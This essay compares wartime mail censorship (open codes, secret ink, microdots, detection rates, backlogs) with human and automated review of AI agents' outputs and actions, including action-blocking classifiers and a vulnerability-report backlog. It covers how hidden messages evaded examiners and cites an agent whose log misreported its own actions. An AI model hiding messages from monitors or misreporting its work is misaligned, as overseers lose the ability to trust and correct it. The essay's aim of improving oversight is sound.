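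Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave twelve employees of a large technology company a web-browsing agent. The participants could read its log, look at screenshots and step in. Together, the participants and the agent got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the agent had logged adding three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the browser showed only two.

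Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary of the task's requirements. The third study tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display. Each study had only twelve people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but a display that saves time and adds false confidence could easily look like a success.

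People also misjudged code in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 participants completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks did not detect. Participants readily noticed the failures, but they often missed the undetected defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others produced evidence of the defect but misread it. In earlier interviews, one regular AI user recalled that discovering a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

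Experts don't always check everything either. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of research papers. One said that an AI's criticism of some code seemed correct but admitted to not having read all the code. Another checked a criticism by asking Claude Code.

Evidence from ordinary work is less discouraging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging) at a company that had told its staff to double their output. If reviewers were letting more bad AI-written code through, the developers who submitted it should have had more bugs to fix. Within a week of an AI-written change, these developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They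 seem to have been busier in general. This is weak evidence, because the study could not establish whether a fix repaired that particular change, and a subtle defect may take months to surface.

### Matching the remedy to the mistake

If a company's reviewers are missing things, hiring more of them or telling them to concentrate may help, depending on the cause of the mistakes.

If a reviewer misses an item but catches it when rested, or when bad items are common, the cause of the miss is probably tiredness or rarity. The radiologists in the hospital study could recognise most of the cancers that readers overlooked in daily practice. Shorter shifts may help with tiredness, and letting people reverse a hasty answer may help with speed. A manager can counter rarity by increasing the share of bad items that reviewers see. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human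 Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tried this on a platform where people label images of blood cells, 20 percent of them cancerous. They mixed in images with known answers to give the labellers feedback. Labellers missed fewer cancerous cells when 50 percent of the feedback images were cancerous than when 20 percent were.

Extra readers help less than one might expect. Epping and colleagues also analysed an experiment in which students missed 51.1 percent of cancerous cells when these made up a tenth of the images. A majority vote of seven students did slightly worse than one student. If each reader catches a bad item with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least two out of three catch it is:

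***p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)**

When each reader catches less than half of the bad items, a majority vote of three readers catches even fewer than one reader alone. If each reader catches 48.9 percent, the majority catches 48.4 percent. Sending an item onward when any of the three flags it would catch 87 percent, but would also nearly triple the false alarms if each reader had a false alarm rate of 1 percent. These calculations assume that readers make mistakes independently, but readers who all see few bad items tend to miss the same ones.

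When rules are unclear, even rested and competent people disagree about the same item. In the browser study, one participant noticed an error in the agent's answer but decided it was acceptable, and others changed their idea of a correct answer as the task went on. Rest would not have helped censors decide whether "corrupt Government" was legitimate criticism. Macnamara's measures suited this problem better. He issued a narrower rule with examples and sent doubtful letters to senior censors, who could decide similar cases the same way. The American agencies needed a single rule book but never agreed on one.

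A reviewer who lacks the necessary expertise may be rested and understand the rules, yet still feel sure of a wrong answer. Other reviewers with the same gap will probably agree, and more time may only make them more confident. The work needs either a specialist, as the letters at Fort Missoula needed someone who read Japanese, or a test that makes a hidden defect cause a visible failure. The programmers in the Python study were good at noticing failures once a check had exposed them. For a coding agent, a scarce expert may therefore be most useful writing better tests, which can run on every later change, rather than reading changes one by one.

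## Finding messages written to look harmless

A rested, well-trained examiner could still pass a dangerous letter if its writer had made it look harmless. The two main methods were open codes and secret ink. In an open code, ordinary words had meanings that the writer and recipient had agreed on, such as "dolls" for ships. With secret ink, the visible text was itself harmless, and the writer added the message in a fluid that stayed invisible until someone heated the paper or applied the right chemical.

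Someone using an open code has to keep writing about dolls or cigars, in whatever numbers the secret message requires, so the letter may sound odd. A letter with a message in secret ink can be about anything, so an examiner can't detect the message by reading the visible text, however carefully.

Many of the people who hid messages weren't spies. In *The Codebreakers*, the historian David Kahn describes an American soldier who tried to tell his parents he was in Tunis by spelling out the name in his father's middle initial, which he changed with each letter home. He forgot to date the letters, they arrived out of order, and his parents wrote back that they couldn't find Nutsi in their atlas.

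### The doll letters

In February 1942, American censors intercepted a letter to Buenos Aires that appeared to come from a woman in Portland, Oregon. According to the FBI's *Velvalee Dickinson Doll Woman*, they passed it on because its contents were unusual. The writer said she had left three "Old English dolls" for repair at a "wonderful doll hospital", and mentioned fish nets and balloons. The FBI's cryptographers decided that the dolls were probably warships, the hospital a shipyard, and the fish nets the anti-submarine nets that protected West Coast ports.

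Four more letters to the same person then came back from Argentina marked "Address Unknown". The post office delivered them to the women named on the envelopes as the senders. The women, who were doll collectors, had not written the letters, but the details about their lives were correct and the signatures looked much like their own. One of them, in Colorado Springs, suspected a New York doll dealer named Velvalee Dickinson, whom she had once been slow to pay. FBI agents matched one letter to Dickinson's typewriter and the other four to machines in hotels where she had stayed. They arrested her in January 1944. She pleaded guilty to breaking the censorship law and received the maximum sentence, ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

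In McDaniel's account, a Seattle woman took a returned letter to the FBI in January 1942, and the censors found others afterwards. The FBI's version is more plausible, because the FBI dates all five letters between January and June 1942, and a letter sent in January could hardly have travelled to Argentina and back by the end of the month.

If the FBI is right, the censors caught one of the five letters by reading it. The other four left the country, either because no examiner opened them or because an examiner saw nothing wrong, and they came back only because the address was bad. One of these is particularly hard to explain, because Dickinson wrote it in May, three months after the first interception, to the same person and under the same Portland woman's name. The censors may not have been watching for either name, or they may have let the letter go to avoid alerting its writer.

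Even with the letters in hand, investigators needed outside information to understand them. One letter reported that a Mr. Shaw had been ill but would be back at work soon. This looks like ordinary news unless the reader knows that the destroyer *Shaw*, which had lost its bow at Pearl Harbor, was about to rejoin the fleet. The FBI could ask the Navy which damaged ships were in which yards, but an examiner with a pile of letters to finish could not.

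### Letters about Victory gardens

Ernest Lehmitz rented rooms to sailors on Staten Island and reported what he learned about ships in New York harbour. He wrote his reports in secret ink between the lines of letters about Victory gardens and California sherry, according to TIME's *Espionage Old Fashioned Spy*.

According to McDaniel, the censors caught Lehmitz because he wrote to an address they already considered suspicious. In February 1942 they intercepted a letter from New York to that address, in Bilbao, Spain, and found the hidden writing. For the next two months they watched for more mail from the same writer, who used two false names, and found secret ink in every letter they intercepted. The FBI then compared the handwriting with the baggage declarations of passengers who had arrived from Portugal, and found a match. Agents watched Lehmitz for more than a year before arresting him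 in June 1943.

Lehmitz was sentenced to thirty years in prison. The judge spared him a death sentence because none of the information he sent after the United States entered the war had reached its destination, according to the Northern Advocate's *Spies Got 30 Years' Gaol* (1943). The authorities could hardly have been sure of that, since they could count only the letters they had caught. Lehmitz had also returned from Germany in March 1941, about nine months before American postal censorship began.

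### How many cases began with reading

In some other well-known cases, an alert reader did start the investigation. In 1915 a British censor noticed that two supposed Dutch businessmen were wiring enormous orders for cigars from one port town after another. They turned out to be German spies, and an order for 5,000 Coronas from Newcastle meant that five cruisers were in port. In the Second World War, an American censor read a letter telling a Swedish firm to dip a shipment of steel drills in acid. He thought this was harsh treatment for drills and recommended an investigation, which found that the drills were hollow and full of smuggled diamonds.

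Reading a letter could not reveal a microdot, a photograph that shrank a typewritten page to the size of a printed full stop. A double agent warned the FBI about microdots in January 1940, but according to Kahn, nobody found one until August 1941, on an envelope carried by a suspected German agent. After that, the censors knew what to look for and found many.

| Case | What first raised suspicion | Began with reading? |
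|---|---|---|
| Cigar orders, 1915 | Implausible quantities | Yes |
| Captured U-boat officers' letters | Unnatural gaps in the handwriting | Yes |
| Diamonds in drills | A strange instruction | Yes |
| Dickinson's letters, 1942 | Odd contents | Yes, for one letter in five |
| Lehmitz's letters, 1942 | The address abroad | No |
| Microdots, 1940–41 | A double agent's tip | No |

Four of the six cases in the table began with reading, but that count can't be used to estimate how well reading works. Writers choose cases that make good stories, and a sharp-eyed censor makes a better story than a search of a card index. The table also leaves out every message that nobody caught. Still, the cases suggest that reading works better against odd wording than against messages hidden outside the words.

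Better evidence may exist. The National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* lists an unpublished nine-volume history of the part American censorship played in counter-espionage, along with case histories and four rolls of microfilm on suspicious letters. Someone could go through these and tally how the cases began.

Censorship staff also thought that context mattered. Pierce (1945), one of the Office of Censorship's secret-ink specialists, wrote in a memo that a study of three years of intercepted agents' letters had found "many factors" besides chemical testing in recognising them. In the First World War, according to *Censorship with ink and scissors and seeking for information material*, Austria-Hungary's censors looked for secret writing particularly in the mail of people suspected of spying or desertion.

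### Prisoners' letters that German censors passed

The British and Americans used hidden messages too. MI9, the British intelligence branch that helped prisoners of war escape, taught selected servicemen a letter code before they went into action. The American service MIS-X had a similar arrangement with American prisoners. The Escape Line (2013) reports that MI9's code users made up about 1 percent of the army and navy, most fighter pilots and 6 percent of other aircrew.

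If soldiers trained to write in code were as likely as others to be captured, about 1% of British army prisoners could do so. They would also have sent ordinary letters, so coded letters may have made up well under 1% of the mail a German camp censor read. That is still far more than the share of spies' letters in ordinary overseas mail, and camp censors knew exactly which route to watch.

John Pryor, a British naval officer captured during the Dunkirk evacuation, hid coded information about the submarine HMS *Undine* in his letters home. The letters passed the German censors and went to British agents before his family saw them, according to Vermont Public's *World War II Code Is Broken Decades After POW Used It* (2013). Intelligence officials warned prisoners' relatives that some letters would read a little strangely. The warning suggests that relatives could notice oddities the German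 censors missed, because they knew how the prisoner normally wrote.

Knowing that a letter contained a code was not enough to read it. The University of Plymouth's *John Pryor Letter* describes how researchers there failed several times to decipher Pryor's letters before David McMullan, a mathematics professor, succeeded with help from the little that was known about MI9's codes. American censors early in the war would have given up much sooner, because their rules allowed no more than half an hour on a suspected code, on the theory that anyone who hadn't solved it by then never would.

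Nobody seems to have published how many people used the MI9 and MIS-X codes, how many messages they sent or what share the Germans detected. Pryor's success is only one man's experience, so it can't show how often coded messages got past the censors. German censors did catch some coded letters, at least in the First World War. Western Michigan University holds one that a French prisoner wrote in 1918, which German censors intercepted and their experts deciphered.

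The British faced the same problem with captured German sailors. According to an apparently wartime report on the U-boat Archive website, the ordinary English censor did not know the U-boat crews' code, so all mail to and from naval prisoners went to specialists at Cockfosters, north of London, who tested it for hidden messages. In one message they deciphered, a sender in Kiel asked whether secret material on a captured submarine had been destroyed. The ordinary censor only had to see from the envelope that a letter was to or from a naval prisoner, and did not need to recognise the code.

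### The cost of looking harder

Detecting secret ink required laboratory tests, which were slow. Fiset writes that the Office of Censorship's laboratory in Washington could test only a sample of the mail, or at most all the letters of a few suspects. The field stations tested every suspicious letter and a random share of the rest. Sometimes they tested all mail to or from one city for a week.

American examiners reportedly opened a million letters a week. If each test took five minutes, which is a guess, testing every letter would have required more than 1,700 technicians working 48 hours a week.

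Tests for secret ink might have found very little. In the First World War, the American army's censors in France tested soldiers' letters for it. *Censoring Letters and Looking for Spies*, Old Magazine Articles' modern summary of a 1919 article in the army newspaper *The Stars and Stripes*, reports that only one letter in 50,700 had information useful to the enemy in invisible ink. The summary describes the 50,700 as the letters the soldiers wrote, but an army of two million men wrote far more than that, so it is presumably the number tested. At five minutes each, the tests would have taken one technician about two years.

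One success is also too few to estimate the true rate precisely. Even if the censors chose the letters at random and the tests missed nothing, the rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about one in 9,000 to one in two million.

A positive test did not mean that a letter was dangerous, either, because the test detected any secret writing, and most secret writing was harmless. During the Second World War, many American boys in secret clubs wrote to each other in fruit juice or vinegar. McDaniel writes that the censors could not tell a ten-year-old's message from a spy's, so every case needed an investigation. FBI agents explained to parents why their sons had to stop, and in theory the boys could have faced ten years in prison.

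Most of the letters that reached investigators were unimportant too. By Kahn's figures, American censors passed about 4,600 suspicious letters to the FBI and other agencies during the war, and about 400 proved to be of some importance. Roughly one in twelve is an excellent rate for such rare items, but investigators still spent time on about 4,200 letters for little or no result.

People looking for codes can also find them where there are none. In late 1944, Irving writes, a telegram from London to Basel came under suspicion of hiding a message about a German town behind Allied lines. Its vowels formed a mathematical pattern. Another censor had accidentally created the pattern by rewording the telegram.

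Accidents like this become common if a service checks for enough patterns. Suppose a codebreaker looks for 100 different patterns in every telegram, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in a harmless one. If the patterns are independent, the share of harmless telegrams that show at least one is:

**1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100 ≈ 1%**

In 100,000 harmless telegrams, about 1,000 would look suspicious. Adding more patterns might catch another spy, but it would also add false alarms, which codebreakers often couldn't resolve. If they suspected a code but failed to solve it, they couldn't show that the letter was either harmful or safe. Kahn writes that censors were not supposed to alter such letters, but sometimes did to destroy the suspected code.

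### Leaving less room for a message

Censors could also make a hidden message useless without finding it. Staff at the New York station once worried that the positions of the hands in a shipment of watches might carry a message, so they moved the hands and rearranged the watches. This would have destroyed any message, and the buyer lost nothing, because he was going to set the watches anyway.

Rewording a telegram works in much the same way. A censor who replaces some words with synonyms will usually disrupt a code that depends on the exact words or letters, and the honest recipient still gets the news. But rewording does little against a code that depends on the meaning. If Dickinson had cabled that her doll would be repaired by the first week of February, a censor could have reworded the whole message and Tokyo would still have learned when the ship would be ready.

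Censors often banned a subject when honest senders needed the exact details. On 31 August 1943, the Office of Censorship announced an agreement with the British to stop cabled orders for flowers between the United States and Europe. The kind, number or colour of the flowers might have been a code, and a censor could not change them without annoying the customer. Censors also banned chess games, knitting instructions, students' grades and small children's scribbles from international mail. Price wrote in his official report, which flyingpenguin quotes, that chess games were stopped because the symbols "might or might not be entirely innocent".

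The rules for cables and telephone calls were also strict. Cable senders needed special permission for standard holiday greetings and had to give their full name and address. One censor insisted on these details for a cable from King George in London, signed only "George", and was told that the full name was George Rex and the address was Buckingham Palace. Callers could speak only English, French, Spanish or Portuguese, and could not use numbers or words that might be a code.

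Businesses got an exception because the war economy depended on them. They could use any of nine commercial codes if they marked each message to show which code it used. These codes were mainly for shortening telegrams, and a censor with the right code book could look up what a message meant. Some banks could also add "test words" to prove that a message was genuine. Because test words had private meanings, the censors had to trust the bank.

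The official report called the protection of merchant shipping "wholly successful", because nobody had reported that an intercepted message led to the loss of a ship. This is weak evidence that the bans worked, since survivors of a submarine attack seldom knew how the submarine had found them.

### Special paper for internees

For prisoners and internees, the censors controlled the paper. The American camps' 24-line letter form had a glazed, sensitised surface meant to reveal secret writing. It folded to form its own envelope, so it had no gummed seams. The rules also banned postage stamps, because some internees had hidden messages under them. Fiset judges these measures more successful than laboratory testing, although he gives no count of the messages they stopped. They had the advantage of applying to every letter, while the laboratory could test only a few.

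The form also had INTERNEE OF WAR printed on the outside in large letters, to help postal staff recognise it. By mid-1944 many internees had sons fighting in the American forces, and anyone who saw a letter from one of these fathers could tell that the soldier's father was an interned enemy alien. Some fathers hid the form inside an ordinary envelope, and some censors sent those letters back.

After complaints, the Office of Censorship let parents write to their sons on ordinary paper, and local censors read these letters with special care. It refused to do the same for letters to brothers. Germans writing to civilians in Latin America could use ordinary envelopes, but they still had to write on the special paper and had to address each envelope in front of a camp employee.

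In some of these cases the censors could have met the same security need with less harm to honest writers. With a small code number on the form, postal staff could have identified it without revealing what it was to a whole barracks. The flower ban was harder to relax, because the details that made an order useful to a customer could also carry a code.

### Applying this to AI outputs

A careful reader can also miss something harmful in an AI output. The wartime remedies offer some guidance, although applying them to AI is an inference.

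Context probably helps most. An examiner with one of Dickinson's letters had only an odd page about dolls, but the FBI worked out what most of the dolls stood for once it had five letters, the collectors' statements and the Navy's repair records. A reviewer may likewise learn more from the user's request, the system's earlier steps and the effects of its actions than from rereading the final answer. The request is especially useful because it lets the reviewer check whether anyone asked for what the system did.

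Users can help in the way the doll collectors did. A user who finds an email that an agent sent in their name without their request knows immediately that something is wrong, while an outside reviewer might think the email is normal. The collectors saw the forged letters only because of a bad address. A company could avoid relying on chance by giving users a short, plain list of everything an agent has done on their behalf. Many users would ignore the list, but a few who read it would be enough to expose a recurring fault.

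Context takes time to read. If it triples the time per output, reading it for randomly chosen outputs is worthwhile only if recall more than triples, say from 20 percent to over 60. It makes more sense for the few dozen cases a week that software has already flagged. Collecting full context on every output would also show reviewers more of users' private conversations.

Restricted formats can save far more work, where they fit. Suppose a clinic's booking assistant can send only 40 fixed replies, with spaces for a date and a time. Even if it sends a million messages a day, a person can read all 40 replies in an hour, and a simple program can check that nothing else goes out. Someone would still have to test separately for cases where the assistant sends a patient the wrong reply, and patients could no longer ask why an appointment had moved and get a real explanation. A company could keep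 free text for questions that need it and use fixed replies for the rest, much as the censors banned private codes but allowed nine commercial ones.

Rewording is less promising. A second system could rewrite an answer before the user sees it, but a faithful rewrite would preserve any bad medical advice in the original. The second system could also introduce errors, and a changed dose or line of code can do more damage than an altered telegram. A company that rewords outputs should keep the originals, so that a reviewer who finds something strange can tell which system put it there.

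## Acting on flagged items and the cost of delay

When a censor found something suspicious in a message, someone had to decide what to do with the message. Honest senders had to wait for that decision, and many waited just as long even when nothing was wrong with their messages.

### Eight choices for a cable censor

McDaniel describes a man at Pearl Harbor who wanted to cable his friends the dates he would leave Hawaii and reach the mainland. The censors refused because the dates would have revealed when his ship sailed and docked. Under rules from February 1942, a cable censor could choose from eight actions. The table applies them to a similar, invented cable: "Sailing Tuesday, arriving San Francisco Sunday, please bring car."

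| Action | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Pass | The cable goes out with both dates in it |
| Delay | The cable waits, perhaps until the ship has docked |
| Paraphrase | "Home soon and will need a lift" |
| Delete a part | "Please bring car" |
| Suppress | Nothing goes out |
| Cancel | Nothing goes out |
| Return for correction | The sender rewrites it without the dates |
| Refer | The chief cable censor decides or gives advice |

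McDaniel doesn't explain how suppressing a cable differed from cancelling it. Either way, a censor had five choices between letting a message through and stopping it.

These choices mattered because most doubtful messages were probably harmless. Suppose a cable has a 0.5 percent chance of being harmful. Letting a harmful cable through does 1,000 units of damage, stopping a harmless one does 10, and returning any cable for correction does 1 but removes the danger. On average, passing the cable does 5 units of damage and stopping it does almost 10, so a censor with only those two options should pass it. Returning it does only 1 unit of damage. With these invented numbers, returning a cable is the best choice whenever the chance of harm is between 0.1 and 90 percent.

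The advantage is smaller if the correction leaves some of the danger, as rewording often did with open codes. Senders also had to cooperate. The man at Pearl Harbor tried to disguise his dates and paid a $200 fine when the censors caught him.

Censors of other kinds of communication had fewer choices. A telephone censor could interrupt a call or cut it off, but could not pause a live conversation to ask Washington for advice. According to Fiset, censors in the American internment camps could black out a passage, cut it out with a blade, or condemn the whole letter and return it.

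Delaying mail worked best when the secrets in it soon went out of date, since a sailing date is of little use to a submarine crew once the ship has docked. Armies in the First World War also delayed mail without reading it. Hanna (2014), in *War Letters*, writes that they customarily held back outgoing mail before major battles. An embargo doesn't depend on censors spotting the dangerous letters, but it holds up every harmless letter too, and families grew anxious when letters stopped.

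### What action rates can show

Three services left figures for how often they acted on what they read.

| Service | Action | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration service censors, US internment camps | Anything more than minor cuts | under 2% |
| US prisoner-of-war mail unit, 1942 | Writing a submission slip | about 1.6% (1 in 64) |
| French censors at Amiens, 1917 | Destroying the item | about 0.7% (156 of almost 23,000) |

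The rates count different things, though they look similar. The prisoner-of-war unit could write a submission slip and still release the letter. The immigration service's figure combines letters that had small cuts with untouched ones, so it can't be used to work out how often the censors cut anything.

At Amiens, 149 of the 156 destroyed items were picture postcards. Hanna explains that censors often objected to cards showing ruined villages because they revealed where the soldier was. The censors destroyed only seven other items, or about one in 3,300. If the army had allowed the postcards, the destruction rate would have fallen by more than 95 percent, but the rest of the mail would have been just as dangerous.

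An action rate therefore indicates which rules people break most often, but it is poor evidence of danger. A low rate could mean that few letters were dangerous, that writers were careful or that censors missed dangerous information. The danger also depended on where a letter was going. Captain Adams wrote in *Operations of Base Censor's Office* that information could be harmless in a letter to the United States but very dangerous in a letter to another soldier in France, because the Germans might find the letter on a prisoner or a body.

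The same caution applies to a company that announces how many AI actions it has blocked. One rule against a common but minor action could account for nearly all of them, so the company should break the total down by rule.

### The Fort Stanton trial

In 1943 Byron Price, the US director of censorship, wanted the prisoner-of-war unit to read internees' domestic mail as well as the international mail it already read. He argued that a single letter that bypassed the unit could break a chain of information. Willard Kelly, the immigration service official in charge of enemy aliens, objected that this would slow the mail. In June he wrote that mail handling was perhaps the detainees' most serious and constant complaint, and that he doubted the extra reading would be worth the delay.

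That summer Kelly gave in to pressure from Price's office and naval intelligence, and agreed to a two-month trial on one group, the German seamen whom the immigration service held at Fort Stanton in New Mexico. They had scuttled their cruise ship, the *Columbus*, off New Jersey in 1939 to keep it from the British. The prisoner-of-war unit, by then in New York, began processing their domestic mail on 20 August.

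The trial produced two submission slips. Processing took thirteen days on average, almost twice as long as the Office of Censorship had promised. The seamen protested to the Swiss Legation, which represented Germany's interests in the United States, and it intervened successfully. The Office of Censorship then stopped trying to take over internees' domestic mail.

Fiset doesn't report what the slips contained or how many letters the unit read. At its 1942 rate of one slip for every 64 letters, the unit would have written two slips after reading 128 letters. Several hundred seamen probably exchanged more domestic letters than that in two months, even though most of their mail was international. So the domestic letters were probably less useful than the unit's usual mail, but one of the slips could still have been important.

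Officials had also worried from the start that a complaint about double censorship could lead Germany or its allies to retaliate against interned Americans.

Still, the trial was a sensible way to settle the argument, because it measured what the extra reading found and how long it took for one group before anyone extended the reading to every camp. An AI company could test a new review step the same way, by applying it to one team's agents for two months and recording the faults it catches and the hours it adds.

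A censorship service could sometimes shorten the delay without reading less mail. In late 1942, letters to internees in the army's camps went first to the camp, then to New York for censoring, then back to the camp. After complaints, the Office of Censorship rented a post office box in New York and gave internees form letters to tell their correspondents the new address. Letters sent there skipped the first trip to the camp, which removed some of the delay.

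### The 24-hour rule

The American Base Censor's Office in Paris had been much faster in the First World War. Its rule was to forward all mail within 24 hours, though mail in foreign languages sometimes took 48. The rule exempted letters that called for disciplinary action, which made sense because it gave staff more time for the few letters where a mistake could get someone punished.

The rule covered only the time a letter spent in the Paris office. Adams noticed that soldiers had occasionally dated their letters two weeks or more before the postmark. He attributed this to censoring by the soldier's own unit and the journey to the nearest army post office. A letter could wait two weeks for a busy platoon commander and the Paris office would still meet its target. Likewise, an AI company that times its reviewers from when they open a case will not measure how long the case waited beforehand.

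A time limit also puts pressure on the quality of review, as it did when the overloaded Paris office neglected re-censoring.

### How a backlog grows

A small shortage of readers can cause a long wait if it lasts. The backlog grows according to a simple formula:

**backlog = (items arriving per day − items read per day) × days**

If 10,000 items arrive every day and staff read 9,500, the backlog grows by 500 a day. After 30 days, 15,000 items are waiting, and if staff take the oldest first, a new item waits about 1.6 days. An office with a 24-hour limit would start to miss that limit after 19 days, when the backlog reached 9,500.

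Hiring enough people to read 10,000 items a day would stop the backlog from growing but would not shrink it. With enough people to read 10,500, the office would need another 30 days to clear it. The office could instead avoid a backlog by passing 500 items a day unread, but it would then read only 95 percent of the items.

Queues also form when reviewers have enough time on average, because cases arrive in bursts and some take longer than others. Suppose one reviewer can settle an average of ten cases an hour, and both arrivals and time per case vary at random. In the simplest standard queueing model, the average number of hours from arrival to decision is **1 ÷ (10 − cases arriving per hour)**.

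| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |

If a manager gave a reviewer who is idle for a fifth of the day enough extra cases to be busy 95 percent of the time, the average case would take four times as long to clear. That may not matter for reading old logs, but it matters a lot if an agent has stopped work until it gets an answer.

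### Reviewing before or after an AI acts

Review before an action can prevent harm, but it slows the agent. Review afterwards lets the agent keep working, but it can't undo an irreversible action, however fast it is. It can only limit harm that would otherwise continue or happen again. Suppose a fault affects one output in 10,000 from a system that produces a million a day. If reviewers find the fault and engineers fix it within a day, users receive about 100 bad outputs. If finding and fixing it takes thirteen days, as processing did in the Fort Stanton trial, they receive about 1,300.

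If a company delays the effect of an agent's actions, it can sometimes get most of the benefit of review without making the agent wait. Files the agent deletes could go to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, and its emails could go out after a ten-minute delay. A person could then review an action after the agent has moved on but before any damage becomes permanent. This works less well if the agent's next step depends on a reply to an email.

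Some developers now let software decide which actions to hold. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, when a classifier in Claude Code blocks a risky action, such as deleting many files or sending out sensitive data, the agent has to try a different approach. This is closest to the cable censor's "return for correction", except that the action is sent back immediately and no person has to handle it.

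The default limits depend partly on an action's destination. According to Anthropic's settings guide, the classifier treats only the user's working folder and the online copies of that project as trusted. It blocks the agent from sending code to the company's other projects or writing to a team's cloud storage until someone adds those places to the trusted list. But it allows changes to the project's main branch, which could be riskier than writing to the team's storage if the company automatically releases whatever is on that branch, so the defaults won't suit everyone.

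### How long agents wait for people

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions with GitHub's Copilot agent from one week in June 2026. In the median case, the agent worked for 63 seconds after a user's request and used tools four times, for example to edit a file or run a test. It then typically sat idle for minutes until the user wrote again.

SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington website, has similar records for Claude and for OpenAI's Codex. The median wait for a user's next message was 86 seconds, but one wait in ten lasted longer than about 15 minutes and one in a hundred longer than 11 hours. These users were writing new instructions rather than approving actions, and some were presumably away from their computers.

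The figures still give a rough idea of how much delay approvals could add. If each of the four tool uses needed an approval that took 86 seconds, about a minute of work would take almost seven minutes. If one approval in ten took more than 15 minutes, independently of the others, about a third of four-approval requests would include at least one wait that long (1 − 0.9⁴).

Actual approvals seem to take much less time than that. SyFI TraceLab compared the total time for about 338,000 Codex tool calls with the time the tools themselves were running. The difference was about 130 hours, or 22 percent of the total, and waits for approval probably explain some of it. That averages only 1.4 seconds per call, but most of the calls may never have gone to a person, so the average is a poor guide to how long an agent waited when a call did.

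AI companies seldom publish how long a flagged conversation or agent run waits for a reviewer. Public evidence is better for a related queue, the one for security flaws that AI has found in software.

### When finding outruns fixing

In Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, its Claude models search important software for security flaws. People then have to check whether each flaw is real, report it to the software's maintainers and write a fix. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, as of 2 November:

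| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Anthropic describes human checking as the "rate limiting step". More than 31,000 possible flaws had not been reviewed by the outside firms, and Anthropic had not yet reported some confirmed ones because it lacked the capacity.

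The next queue, of flaws waiting for maintainers to fix them, was growing too. In May, according to figures from the same dashboard that Openwall (2026) quoted, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97. Over the next 164 days, the totals rose by about 21 reports and three fixes a day. The backlog of reported but unfixed flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At three fixes a day, maintainers would need about four years to clear it, even if no new reports arrived. This projection is rough because fixes lag behind reports and maintainers will decide not to fix some flaws.

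In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported a lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in early September, while findings had grown by 11,813. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. The larger number is the better measure of how maintainers handled the reports. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws. Even with 629 fixes, seven out of eight reported flaws remained unfixed.

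VulnCheck also noted that duplicates had jumped from two to 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The jump therefore looks more like a failure to sort the findings before reporting them, which also takes up maintainers' time. VulnCheck was probably wrong to take it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while the reports waited.

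In October, Anthropic started a service that lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) said the company was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything. This took the reports out of Anthropic's queue but left the checking to the maintainers.

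The results at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, show how much work that can be. Of 34 reports from Anthropic that curl had published, its maintainers decided that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, and they had not yet decided on the other nine. This is far worse than the outside firms' 94 percent confirmation rate, but curl's reports may not be typical, and the firms count a real bug as valid even if the maintainers don't intend to fix it. In late October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws and asked people to post them publicly.

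Poor severity ratings make a backlog harder to manage. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. When nine in ten reports are rated urgent, a maintainer who takes those first still has to work through most of the queue.

The delay has done little visible damage so far. VulnCheck knew of only two cases of attackers using any of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. But those 442 don't include most of the unfixed flaws, whose details are still secret. Attackers with similar AI tools could find those flaws on their own.

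Better evidence in each report might help more than finding flaws faster. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that checks every flaw before reporting it and includes reproducible evidence in the report. Maintainers had fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings. He has an interest in the comparison, and the flaws he reported may have been easier to fix. Still, maintainers could borrow the cable censor's "return for correction" and send back any report that doesn't include a working demonstration of the flaw. The sender, who has the AI, would then do more of the checking.

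## Measuring what the reviewers miss

Censorship offices counted the letters they stopped and the slips they wrote, but those counts don't show how many letters examiners wrongly passed. A search found no measured miss rate for wartime mail censorship.

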